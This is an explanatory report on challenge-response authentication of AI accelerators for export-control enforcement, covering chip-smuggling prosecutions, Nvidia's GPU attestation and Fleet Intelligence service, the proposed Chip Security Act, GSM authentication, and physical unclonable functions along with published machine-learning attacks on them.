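# Challenge-response authentication of AI chips and their operators for compute governance

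## What does a challenge-response exchange prove, and what is a governance key?

Challenge-response authentication checks who or what is at the other end of a connection. One party, the verifier, sends a value that nobody could have predicted. The other party, the prover, must return an answer that only the holder of a particular secret could have worked out. Phones, bank cards and car keys use this method. Researchers have proposed using it for compute governance, the attempt to steer AI development through its hardware. It would be applied to AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses Prover and Verifier for states, one trying to show that it keeps an agreement and the other judging the evidence. In the exchanges described here, the prover may also be a chip, a company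 or a licensing office.

The United States requires a licence to export advanced accelerators to China, and enforcement still depends partly on in-person warehouse inspections. A criminal case in New York shows how badly such inspections can fail. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, to hide that the real ones were gone. The manufacturer's compliance team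 audited the warehouse stock in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Before a later inspection by the Department of Commerce, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the dummies.

One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The company is not a defendant.

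Chip labels can be removed or replaced. GZERO Media reports that a ring in a Texas case allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from $160 million worth of chips, and EconoTimes adds that prosecutors accuse a Houston warehouse of applying a nonexistent brand's name. The inspectors are also a weak point. GZERO Media notes that local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell, often do the checks, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

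Anyone who has read the serial number on a case can copy it. Challenge-response is attractive for export control because a replica with no working electronics can carry the right serial number but cannot compute the answer to a question the inspector has just made up. However, a genuine server that is unplugged in storage cannot answer either. A rule that relied on these checks would have to require owners to power up and connect stored hardware, and specify in advance what an inspector should conclude if a server does not respond.

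### Two forms of the exchange

In *Challenge-Response Protocol*, a glossary entry from the US standards body NIST, the prover combines the challenge either with a secret that the verifier also knows or with a private key that the verifier does not know. Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone make the same division in their *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, and they classify fixed passwords as weak authentication and challenge-response as strong.

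In the shared-secret form, the manufacturer writes a random key K into the chip and gives the verifier a copy, filed under the chip's serial number. To run a check, the verifier generates a nonce, an unpredictable value that it will use only once, and sends it to the chip. The chip returns

answer = MAC(K, nonce)

A MAC, or message authentication code, is a function that turns a key and a message into a short string of bits. Without the key, nobody should be able to produce the right string for a new message, even after seeing the strings for many earlier ones. The verifier fetches its own copy of K, repeats the computation on the same nonce and accepts the chip if the results match.

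In the public-key form, the chip holds a private key and the verifier holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. The chip returns

answer = Sign(private key, nonce)

and the verifier feeds the nonce, the signature and the public key into a checking algorithm that outputs yes or no.

The two forms differ most in what the verifier has to protect. A burglar who copies the verifier's database in the shared-secret form can from then on answer for every chip in it. The same burglar in the public-key form comes away with public keys, which are useless for answering. The forms also differ as evidence. A verifier that holds K could have computed the answer itself, so a MAC convinces nobody else. A signature can persuade a court or another government that the private key signed that particular nonce, although the outsider still has to trust someone's account of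 when the nonce was chosen. (A verifier can also manage without any key, by storing challenges together with their correct answers before the check takes place. These precomputed pairs have problems of their own.)

The verifier uses a nonce to ensure that each response is fresh. If the challenge were always the same, an eavesdropper could record one valid response and replay it forever. Challenges that are too short carry a smaller risk of the same attack. If an attacker has recorded responses to about a million (2^20) different challenges and the verifier picks 32-bit nonces at random, the chance that the attacker already has the response to the next one is 2^20/2^32, or 1 in 4,096. With 128-bit nonces, the chance is a negligible 1 in 2^108.

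Challenges must also be unpredictable. Values from a simple counter never repeat, but an attacker who borrows the chip for an afternoon can collect its responses to next month's values in advance.

The MAC-based standard ISO/IEC 9798-4 (1999) permits time stamps and sequence numbers, as well as random challenges, for rejecting old answers. Either alternative needs only one message, from prover to verifier, while a random challenge needs two. However, a time stamp is reliable only if the clock is, and a sequence number requires the verifier to remember the last value it accepted. When the hardware's owner has a motive to set the clock back, a random challenge is safer because the verifier relies only on its own randomness.

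If the answer is a MAC of n bits, one blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2^n, which is 1 in 4,294,967,296 for 32 bits and about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 for 128 bits. An attacker who could submit a thousand guesses a second would expect to pass a 32-bit check after about fifty days and a 128-bit check after some 10^28 years. A 32-bit answer is enough if the verifier cuts off anyone who fails repeatedly. Limiting attempts does not protect signatures, because an attacker can test candidates against the public key without contacting the verifier. A signature scheme's strength has to come from the hardness of the underlying mathematics.

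These odds also assume that the key is hard to guess. Cryptographers measure this in bits of entropy. NIST defines a value with n bits of entropy as one that is as uncertain to an attacker as a uniformly random n-bit value. If a factory derives a 128-bit key from an eight-digit serial number by a known formula, the key has at most 27 bits of entropy, and an attacker could try all hundred million candidates against one recorded exchange.

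### From a valid answer to "this chip answered"

If the nonce was unpredictable and the cryptography is sound, a valid answer proves only that something with access to the key computed it after the verifier issued the challenge. Under NIST's definition, the verifier also establishes that the claimant "possesses and controls the secret". That wording suits an employee carrying a security token, but it overstates what an answer proves when the key is in a chip in somebody else's data centre, because anyone who can pass messages to the chip can obtain correct answers without possessing its key.

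Inspectors want to draw the much more specific conclusion that the chip on the export licence answered the challenge. This requires four further assumptions.

- The key is unique to the chip. If the manufacturer put one key into a whole production run, a valid answer shows that some member of the run replied and leaves open which.
- The key has never left the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the failure: an owner reads the key out and loads it onto another chip that can run the same protocol. The result is a cloned key. In the shared-secret form a copy exists outside the chip from the start, so the assumption becomes that every copy has stayed in trustworthy hands.
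- Someone enrolled the key correctly. For people, NIST uses enrolment to mean tying an authenticator to an applicant whose identity has passed a check. For a chip, it means recording that a given key belongs to the accelerator with a given serial number, usually at the factory. If a dishonest employee records a key that actually sits on a laptop, the laptop will pass every later check as that accelerator.
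- Nobody relayed the answer, that is, passed the challenge to the genuine chip somewhere else and returned its reply.

The answer does not show whether any of these assumptions holds. With a cloned key, a false enrolment record or a relay, the verifier receives the same bits an honest chip would have sent, so sending more challenges or demanding longer answers cannot make up for a doubtful assumption. Confidence has to come from outside the exchange, based on how the factory generates and records keys, how well the chip resists being opened, and how long the answer takes to arrive. Even if all four assumptions hold, the inspector knows only that the chip is somewhere and working. Connecting it to a particular box on the warehouse floor requires a separate physical check.

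Many schemes have the chip sign more than the nonce. In an attestation, the chip signs the nonce together with a statement about its identity and the firmware it runs, as Nvidia's data-centre accelerators already do. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a secure cryptographic module can work perfectly and still give untrustworthy output if something has corrupted its input. Attestation therefore also depends on the firmware report being accurate, which a valid signature does not prove.

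### Identifying, authenticating, authorising

People often use "authentication" for three different acts. Identifying a device means attaching a name to it, such as a serial number, but a name is only a claim. Authenticating the device means testing that claim, for example with a challenge. Authorising it means deciding what the device, or its operator, may do. Preneel (2023), in *Entity authentication and key establishment*, lists authorisation separately from entity authentication and tells his audience not to use the word "authentication" without defining it.

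The distinction matters in smuggling cases because dummy servers and diverted servers fail different checks. The dummy servers had an identity, on a sticker, but would have failed authentication. The real servers, by then allegedly in China, would have passed it because they were genuine products with their keys in place, but they were not authorised to be there. A check for authenticity alone would therefore approve every diverted machine.

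### Three governance keys

A governance key is any key that a rule about computing hardware depends on. There are three kinds, which differ in who has to prove something and to whom.

The device key is a private key inside one accelerator, which uses it to prove its identity to a regulator, a manufacturer or an automated server. In the location scheme that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, servers at known places send challenges, check each signature against the key unique to the chip, and use the delay to estimate the chip's distance. A thief who copies the key can make other hardware answer as that chip, for example from a permitted country while the real accelerator works elsewhere. Each key covers only one chip, so a smuggler operating on the scale alleged in New York would need thousands of them. A place where many device keys are stored together is therefore a far better target than any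 single chip.

A licence-signing key reverses the roles. An authority holds the private key, and the chip does the verifying. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, proposes that data-centre chips should work only while they hold an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence permits a set amount of computation, and the chip checks the authority's signature with a public key stored in unmodifiable memory. Each licence carries a number in place of a nonce, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. (It would also have to reject an equal number to prevent a licence from being reused immediately.) The licence also names a Device ID, so that an operator cannot use one licence on many chips.

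Whoever steals a licence-signing key can issue any number of permissions for any owner, and every chip that trusts the key will accept them. This makes it by far the most valuable of the three keys. Recovering from a theft is also difficult. The chip holds the public key in unmodifiable memory so that an owner can't substitute another, but this also prevents the authority from replacing a compromised key unless the designers built in a spare.

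The operator credential belongs to the company or person that runs the hardware. Operators use it to prove to an authority that they are the registered party, for instance when requesting a licence or reporting a transfer of chips. If the credential is a long-term secret, a thief can, according to NIST, impersonate its holder until someone resets it. The thief could request licences in the operator's name or file false reports about its chips. Theft of this credential is less worrying than theft of a key inside a chip, because resetting a credential is routine, whereas replacing the chip's key may be impossible.

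The larger problem is that the wrong customer can hold a valid credential. In the New York case, the Southeast Asian buyer was a real company that placed real orders, and prosecutors say false documents presented it as the end user. In a Tampa case, EconoTimes reports, a firm called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, allegedly acted as the buyer of graphics processors bound for China. Either company could have held a valid operator credential and answered every challenge correctly. CNAS holds that on-chip mechanisms need some way of tracking who owns data-centre AI chips. An ownership register would have to record whom the buyer is acting for, which no cryptographic answer can reveal.

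## How does an AI accelerator prove its identity today?

Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator it sells) can already answer a challenge with a device key. The feature comes from confidential computing, a set of techniques for processing data on a rented machine without letting the machine's owner read it. It lets customers check that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered before they send private data. Export enforcement would use the same check, but the GPU's owner may then want it to give a wrong answer.

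### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose an inspector wants to check a GPU in a Malaysian data centre. The GPU contains a device key and a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that device. Another certificate covers the key that signed the first one, and the chain continues up to a root key that Nvidia controls. Because of this chain, the inspector needs only Nvidia's root public key, rather than a list of every GPU's public key.

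The exchange has seven steps, which one can reconstruct from Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a reference list of the results that its verification software reports.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, and software on the server passes it to the GPU.
2. The GPU collects measurements of its firmware and settings. A measurement is a short digest that changes if anyone changes the thing measured. The GPU returns its measurements in a message that follows SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for querying hardware components.
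3. The GPU signs a report that contains the nonce and the measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates up to Nvidia's root, and confirms that the nonce in the report is the one that went into the GPU.
5. The verifier asks an online service whether any certificate in the chain has lost its validity.
6. The verifier fetches the correct measurements for the firmware and driver versions that the GPU reported, and compares them with the ones in the report.
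7. The verifier issues a token that records the outcome of every check.

The list does not name the signature algorithm, so an outsider cannot judge from it how hard the signature would be to forge.

The online query in the fifth step is also a challenge-response exchange. The verifier includes a new nonce so that somebody with a stolen device key cannot reuse a reply from before Nvidia revoked the certificate. The reply lists the certificate as good, revoked or unknown. One reason for revocation, a "hold", produces a separate warning in the token. Under the general standard for certificates, the issuer can later lift a hold. Nvidia could in principle place holds on the certificates of missing GPUs, which would alert anyone who later asked one of them for an attestation. The list does not describe this use, and a GPU with a revoked certificate could still train models for an owner who never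 asks it to attest.

The correct measurements come in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. Nvidia generates one when it builds the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU, and the verifier uses a separate one for the driver. The verifier also checks each manifest's signature and certificates, because an attacker who could substitute a manifest could make altered firmware look correct.

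The token follows a standard format, the Entity Attestation Token. Its top level contains an overall result (true or false), the nonce and a digest of the detailed results. Those results include the GPU's model, an identifier for the individual device, its firmware and driver versions, and whether debugging is enabled.

### Which checks identify the chip

The signature, certificate chain, revocation status and nonce are evidence about which chip responded, while the comparison with Nvidia's manifests is about the software on that chip. A genuine GPU with modified firmware can pass every identity check and still fail the comparison. An inspector looking for counterfeit or missing hardware should therefore read the individual results, since an overall "false" could mean a forged signature, altered firmware or perhaps just a manifest that the verifier failed to download.

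The two kinds of evidence overlap in the firmware identifier, which is in the GPU's certificate and which the verifier checks against the report. Version 2.0 of Nvidia's list includes this check in a single result for the whole certificate chain, so a firmware mismatch looks the same as an invalid certificate. Version 3.0 gives the mismatch its own result and also distinguishes expired certificates from revoked ones. A regulator using these tokens would have good reason to require version 3.0.

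Who generates the nonce also matters. In the oldest version of the list, this is "the CC admin", the person who administers confidential computing on the machine. That is sensible when the administrator wants an honest answer, but an owner who wants to deceive an inspector could replay an old signed report after the GPU is gone, unless the verification service refuses old nonces. The inspector can prevent this by generating the nonce and checking that the token contains the same value.

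The choice of verifier raises a similar problem. Nvidia's *Attestation SDK C++*, a toolkit for programmers, supports local verification on a computer the user chooses and remote verification by the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. If an owner runs the local verifier and forwards the result, an inspector who relies on it must trust the owner's computer. A government could avoid relying on Nvidia's service by running the local verifier on its own machines, but it would still depend on Nvidia for the root key and the manifests.

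The inspector must also match the attested GPU to the paperwork. Export documents and inspectors' lists use serial numbers, but the token has no field labelled as a serial number. Unless the device identifier encodes it, the inspector needs a table from Nvidia that links device identifiers to serial numbers. The whole identification then depends on that table, which is the enrolment record.

### What Fleet Intelligence adds

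Arranging each attestation by hand would limit how many GPUs an inspector could check. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service collects attestations from a whole fleet automatically. Nvidia (2026) presented it in a blog post of 11 May as a way for data-centre operators to monitor their hardware and catch faults early. It became generally available that month, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants.

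The operator has to install Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the operator downloads a program called an agent onto each server, creates an enrolment token on Nvidia's website and runs a command to register the machine. (The enrolment token is a temporary password for registration, unrelated to the attestation token.) The agent then sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. For attestation, it collects signed measurements from the GPU and forwards them to the Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs this integrity check daily or on demand. Nvidia's description does not specify who generates the nonce.

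According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent also records each GPU's serial number, model and unique identifier, along with the server's name, last boot time, network hardware address and public IP address. It takes regular readings of temperature, power draw, memory use and the activity of the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. These readings could help an investigator see whether a supposedly idle cluster was in heavy use. However, they reach Nvidia through software on the operator's server, and the documents describe a GPU signature only for the integrity measurements.

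A server can report wrong data even when no one is cheating. Version 1.3 of the service fixed a bug that had displayed duplicate serial numbers for the GB200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell products, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. An auditor counting serial numbers would have had trouble telling that bug from fraud.

Fleet Intelligence monitors more kinds of GPU than it can authenticate. Nvidia supports the service on its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but provides attestation only on the last two, which leaves out the older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200. The release notes also list Ampere and Ada Lovelace GPUs as hardware the service can monitor. For chips without attestation, the inventory depends on what the operator's server reports.

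Hopper's exclusion does not seem to be due to a hardware limit, since Intel lists both the Hopper H100 and the Blackwell B200 as supported by its own attestation service. Nvidia might therefore be able to extend attestation in Fleet Intelligence to Hopper through software, although it has not explained the restriction.

The gap matters because smugglers deal in older chips too. C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, investigated transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs moving through Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Fleet Intelligence cannot attest any of these GPUs, which belong to the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations.

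Nvidia has limited power over an enrolled GPU. The agent is read-only, so it cannot change the server's configuration. As Tom's Hardware reported when Nvidia first described the software, the company says it contains no kill switch, and Nvidia could not use it to disable GPUs that turned up in China. At most, Nvidia could use the data to work out how they got there.

It is less clear how much Nvidia can see. In its later article on Southeast Asia, Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. Yet the agent sends each server's public IP address to a service run by Nvidia, and an IP address usually reveals the country. Any limit on what Nvidia knows would presumably come from customers' settings or Nvidia's own policy.

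### The location estimate

Nvidia now promotes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify where GPUs are. PC Guide, citing Reuters, describes the method: the service estimates a GPU's location from the communication delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, with an accuracy similar to that of looking up an IP address. (What such delays can prove is a subject in itself.)

This location estimate is much more useful for enforcement if the GPU signs something that ties it to the GPU's identity. Nvidia's documents do not mention such a signature, and several details suggest that the location is a separate piece of data. The list of results in the attestation token includes no location, IP address or measured delay. In the release notes, "location" is a separate field from "verificationCheck", the new name for the integrity check. The agent's list of machine data includes a public IP address but no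 location.

The service also stores locations for groups of machines. Under the v1.1 guide, operators created "compute zones" for machines in the same data centre, state or country and assigned servers to them by hand. According to Nvidia's release notes, the agent has managed the zones since version 1.4.1, and operators can no longer create them through the website. This removes one easy way to mislabel a server, but the agent still runs on a machine the operator controls, and Nvidia does not explain in the notes how the agent assigns servers to zones.

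Version 1.5 lets customers request an inventory report as a PDF signed with an Nvidia certificate. The signature shows that Nvidia issued the report and that nobody has edited it since, but an auditor could easily misread it as proof that the contents are accurate. If the service received a false location, the signed report would include it.

Based on the published evidence, an auditor should trust a Fleet Intelligence record from a Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPU more for the GPU's identity than for its location. A device key supports the claim that a particular genuine GPU responded. The claim that it was in Malaysia at the time rests on a network measurement, and no published documentation shows that the GPU signs that measurement.

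### Who has to use it

Until November 2026, customers could choose whether to install the agent. That month, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg, that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States. Nvidia said customers could use the software to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department of Commerce that enforces export controls. It also said that it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

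CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia made the announcement in the week its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about how the company's chips had reached China. Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no enforcement procedure and no penalty for customers who refuse.

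Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of the hardware in use, since Nvidia said in its May blog post that its own cloud service alone has hundreds of thousands. The announcement does not break down the 100,000 by generation, so nobody outside Nvidia can tell how many of them can produce an attestation.

Someone who diverts a server has no reason to install the agent on it afterwards, so the software is most likely to expose diversion through missing reports, when a GPU that Nvidia sold to a neocloud never enrols or stops responding. To notice this, Nvidia or BIS would have to compare sales records with the list of responding GPUs and investigate the differences, many of which would have innocent causes such as repairs. Some of the service's settings could make this harder. Operators choose how long it keeps their data (365 days by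 default), and since version 1.7 they can have it automatically remove machines that have been offline for a certain time, although removed machines still appear in inventory reports. A rule that relied on these records would need to set a minimum retention period.

An inventory of GPUs also doesn't show who is using them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes the users' identity legally important. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters anywhere in the world need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide more than a certain amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. An operator could break this rule even if every GPU in its data centre were genuine, present and correctly enrolled.

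### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia can change or drop its requirement at any time. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of verification. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and by late 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. According to people familiar with the negotiations, the bill had changed little.

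At the time of the report, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill or released its final text, though it has passed one every year for half a century. Eastland expected the bill to direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is the most detailed guide to what this might mean. *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must be one that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", but only "to the maximum extent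 practicable" and with techniques feasible at the time.

The definition of a mechanism covers security features in software, firmware or hardware, and also physical measures such as periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, reads these as alternatives from which the Commerce Department can choose. Infobae, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, likewise lists site inspections, sworn statements from companies and a system in which the chip sends its position when it connects. On that reading, the March text does not require a challenge-response check. The department could comply by ordering more warehouse audits, the kind of check that the dummy servers in the New York case were allegedly meant to pass. Rehman adds that periodic audits need not be unannounced, and that owners who know when the auditors are coming have time to move the evidence.

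The Commerce Department would therefore choose the mechanism, and it may well favour an electronic one. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, concluded in September 2026 that having chips signal their position would be the cheapest option, and MIT Technology Review considered it the hardest to evade.

### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private technical discussions. According to Infobae's summary of his account to MIT Technology Review, they said words to the effect of "yes, of course we can do that" but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not answer requests for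 comment.

Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, since he wants the bill to pass and nobody from Nvidia has confirmed it. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence. The company told Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a GPU was in, and eight months after the association's objection, it was requiring customers to use the software for government audits. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a belief that locating chips is infeasible in general.

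The industry could still reasonably make a narrower objection, that Fleet Intelligence is untested against operators who divert chips. The service has shown that Nvidia can collect location estimates from operators who install the agent and leave it alone. But the March text calls for reliable verification of illegal diversion, which must work even when the operator is the one diverting the chips. Nvidia's documents describing the service include no test against such an operator. The service's attestation offers some protection, but it has not been shown to protect the location estimate.

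## Can answers recorded in advance replace a secret key?

An owner who copied a GPU's device key could defeat Nvidia's attestation. A verifier that uses precomputed pairs of challenges and answers needs no key, and in some schemes the chip doesn't need one either.

Pairs of challenges and answers recorded in advance can be meant to protect a secret key or to replace one, which is much more ambitious. In GSM, the second-generation mobile phone system, they protect a key shared by the SIM card and the home network. The home network prepares the answers so that foreign networks can check the phone without learning the key. Other schemes rely on manufacturing differences between chips and store no key. The manufacturer has to measure each chip's answers before selling it, and the recorded pairs would have to replace the key.

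### How GSM checks a phone abroad

When a Danish subscriber lands in Kenya and turns on her phone, the Kenyan network needs to check that her SIM card is genuine before it connects her calls and bills the Danish operator. The SIM contains a 128-bit secret key, Ki, and the Danish operator keeps the other copy. If the operator sent Ki to Kenya, anyone with access to the Kenyan network's computers could impersonate the subscriber indefinitely.

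The operator sends authentication triplets instead. The GSM security standard, 3GPP's *TS 43.020* (2021), and Khan and Mitchell's *Retrofitting mutual authentication to GSM using RAND hijacking* (2016) describe the exchange as follows.

1. The phone sends its subscriber number, which tells the Kenyan network who the home operator is.
2. The Kenyan network asks the home operator for authentication data.
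3. The home operator generates several random 128-bit challenges. It combines each one with Ki in an algorithm called A3 to get the expected answer, and in a second algorithm, A8, to get a session key for encrypting calls.
4. The home operator sends these triplets (challenge, answer, session key) to Kenya, where the network stores them.
5. The Kenyan network picks an unused triplet and sends its challenge to the phone.
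6. The SIM performs the same two computations with its own copy of Ki. The phone returns the answer and keeps the session key.
7. The Kenyan network accepts the phone if the answer matches the stored one.

The answer is 32 bits long. Khan and Mitchell put it at 64, but the annex that specifies the algorithm's inputs and outputs, 3GPP's *C.2 Algorithm A3*, sets 32. The standard lets each operator choose its own A3, which is possible because the Kenyan network only compares answers and never computes one. (Some operators chose COMP128, which was weak enough for attackers to recover Ki.)

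A thief who copies the Kenyan network's triplets can pose as the subscriber only to a network that sends one of the challenges in the stolen batch, and Ki remains secret. The Danish operator still holds every subscriber's Ki, so triplets don't reduce the damage from a theft there.

In 3G, according to 3GPP's description, the home network still prepares answers in advance, but it adds a value that lets the phone check the network too. GSM phones cannot check the network, so an attacker can replay old challenges to them.

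A chipmaker could copy the GSM method by giving an inspectorate a batch of precomputed challenge-response pairs for each accelerator, but there is little reason to do so when the accelerator can sign. GSM needed triplets because the SIM and its operator share a secret key, whereas an inspector can check an Nvidia GPU's signature with a public key, which is harmless if stolen. Precomputed pairs are more interesting for compute governance if they remove the need for a key in the chip.

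### Chips with no stored key

*Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) proposed using a chip's physical irregularities as the secret. Chips made from the same design always differ slightly, so a signal takes a little longer to cross a given wire in one chip than in another. A circuit that turns these differences into answers is called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. The challenge selects a path through the circuit, and the answer depends on how long a signal takes to travel along it.

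The researchers measured the delay by connecting the path into a loop and counting how many times a signal went round it in a fixed time. They then took the ratio of the counts from two loops on the same chip, because heat slows both loops by a similar proportion and its effect mostly cancels out.

They tested the idea on programmable chips that they had loaded with identical circuits. Frequencies differed between chips by 5,000 to 30,000 parts per million. Heating a chip from 25°C to 50°C changed its raw frequency by 50,000 parts per million, enough to hide its identity, but changed the ratio by only 100. Taking 10,000 as a typical difference between chips and 100 as typical noise, they estimated the information in one measurement as

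½ log₂(1 + 10,000/100) ≈ 3.3 bits

Ten measurements would give about 33 bits, enough to tell 10 billion chips apart. This estimate was extrapolated from a small number of chips and assumed that the noise follows a bell curve, which the researchers acknowledged was not really true.

Before issuing a chip, the authority measures and stores a set of challenge-response pairs. It must keep the list secret, and it must use each pair only once because anyone who observes an exchange learns the answer. When the list runs out, the owner returns the chip so the authority can measure more pairs, which Gassend and colleagues call "recharging".

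Their definition of a PUF requires that answers be hard to predict for an attacker "who no longer has the device". That suits a bank card that a thief has for an afternoon. The condition matters a great deal for export control because the owner of an accelerator may have it for years and can query it as often as the hardware allows.

Gassend and colleagues thought the most plausible attack was to build a software model of the PUF from its answers. They tested this on a simple circuit with 12 stages, measuring all 4,096 possible paths. A model that treated each path's delay as the sum of its components' delays had errors of 5 to 30 parts per million per step, about as small as the environmental noise. They concluded that such a model might break simple circuits, and recommended circuits in which the delays do not simply add up.

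### Learning a PUF from its answers

*Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) showed that machine learning could break several of the leading designs. Srinivas Devadas, who had worked on the 2002 paper, was a co-author.

The simplest design they broke was the arbiter PUF. Two signals race through a series of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether they cross over or go straight. An arbiter at the end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first.

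A 64-stage arbiter PUF has 2^64 possible challenges, about 18 billion billion, so nobody could record every answer. But its behaviour depends on only 65 numbers. The difference between the two arrival times is approximately

Δ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w₆₄Φ₆₄ + w₆₅

The weights w are combinations of the delays in that particular chip. Each Φ depends only on the challenge. Φ₁ is +1 if the signals cross an even number of times from stage 1 onwards and −1 if the number is odd, Φ₂ is the same from stage 2 onwards, and so on. The sign of Δ determines the answer. An attacker with enough recorded pairs can estimate the weights with standard statistical methods, and can then calculate the answer to any challenge without the chip.

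The number of challenge-response pairs that Rührmair and colleagues needed grew only linearly, or slightly faster, with the size of the PUF. They used a desktop computer worth less than €1,000 and a cluster worth about €30,000. Most PUFs of this kind run at a few megahertz, so even brief access to a chip yields many pairs.

*Machine learning attacks on 65nm Arbiter PUFs* reports that 500 challenge-response pairs were enough to model a 64-stage PUF on a real chip with 90% accuracy.

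Whether 90% accuracy is enough depends on how many mistakes the verifier tolerates. If a check consists of 64 one-bit answers, a model that gets each bit right 90% of the time would get all 64 right about once in 850 attempts, and a 98% model about once in four. But a genuine PUF also makes mistakes because it is noisy. If the verifier allows six wrong bits for this reason, the 90% model passes slightly more than half the time and the 98% model almost always. Rührmair and colleagues' models predicted the answers more reliably than the real chips would have repeated them, so a verifier could not have excluded the models without also rejecting genuine chips.

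### Making the answers harder to learn

Designers responded by combining several arbiter PUFs. In an XOR arbiter PUF, all the components receive the same challenge, and the chip outputs 1 if an odd number of them produce a 1. The attacker sees only this combined bit. Rührmair and colleagues found that the computing time needed for an attack rose steeply with the number of components. But adding components also makes the output less reliable, because the combined bit is wrong whenever an odd number of them err.

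By 2022, attackers could predict the responses of 64-bit XOR PUFs with up to nine components at about 98% accuracy, according to *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022). Larger ones had resisted attacks that used 100 million challenge-response pairs, provided a protocol stopped attackers from querying the chip freely.

*Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) describes an attack on PUFs with up to 15 components in which the attacker chooses the challenges. It also lists an earlier attack by Becker that worked on PUFs with 32 components by using the reliability of each answer to infer the components' delays. An accelerator's owner could choose and repeat challenges at will unless the chip prevented it.

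Gassend and colleagues proposed a controlled PUF, in which a surrounding circuit restricts access by passing the raw answer through a one-way function before the chip releases it. The attacker therefore never sees the data needed to model the PUF. The chip must first correct the noise in the raw answer, because one wrong bit would change the whole output. Rührmair and colleagues agreed that this design prevents modelling from outside the chip, but warned that an attacker who can probe the signals between the PUF and the surrounding circuit can still build a model.

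Alternatively, the chip can keep the answers internal and use them to generate an ordinary secret key. Modelling attacks do not apply to a PUF with only one fixed challenge. The chip then has a device key again, but it may be harder to read out than a key in conventional memory.

Designers are still proposing new PUFs, and their evidence is often that their own attacks failed. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) describes one with 32-bit challenges and answers. The designers trained several standard machine-learning models on its challenge-answer pairs. The models fit the training data perfectly but predicted new bits with only 50% to 51% accuracy and never predicted a complete answer correctly.

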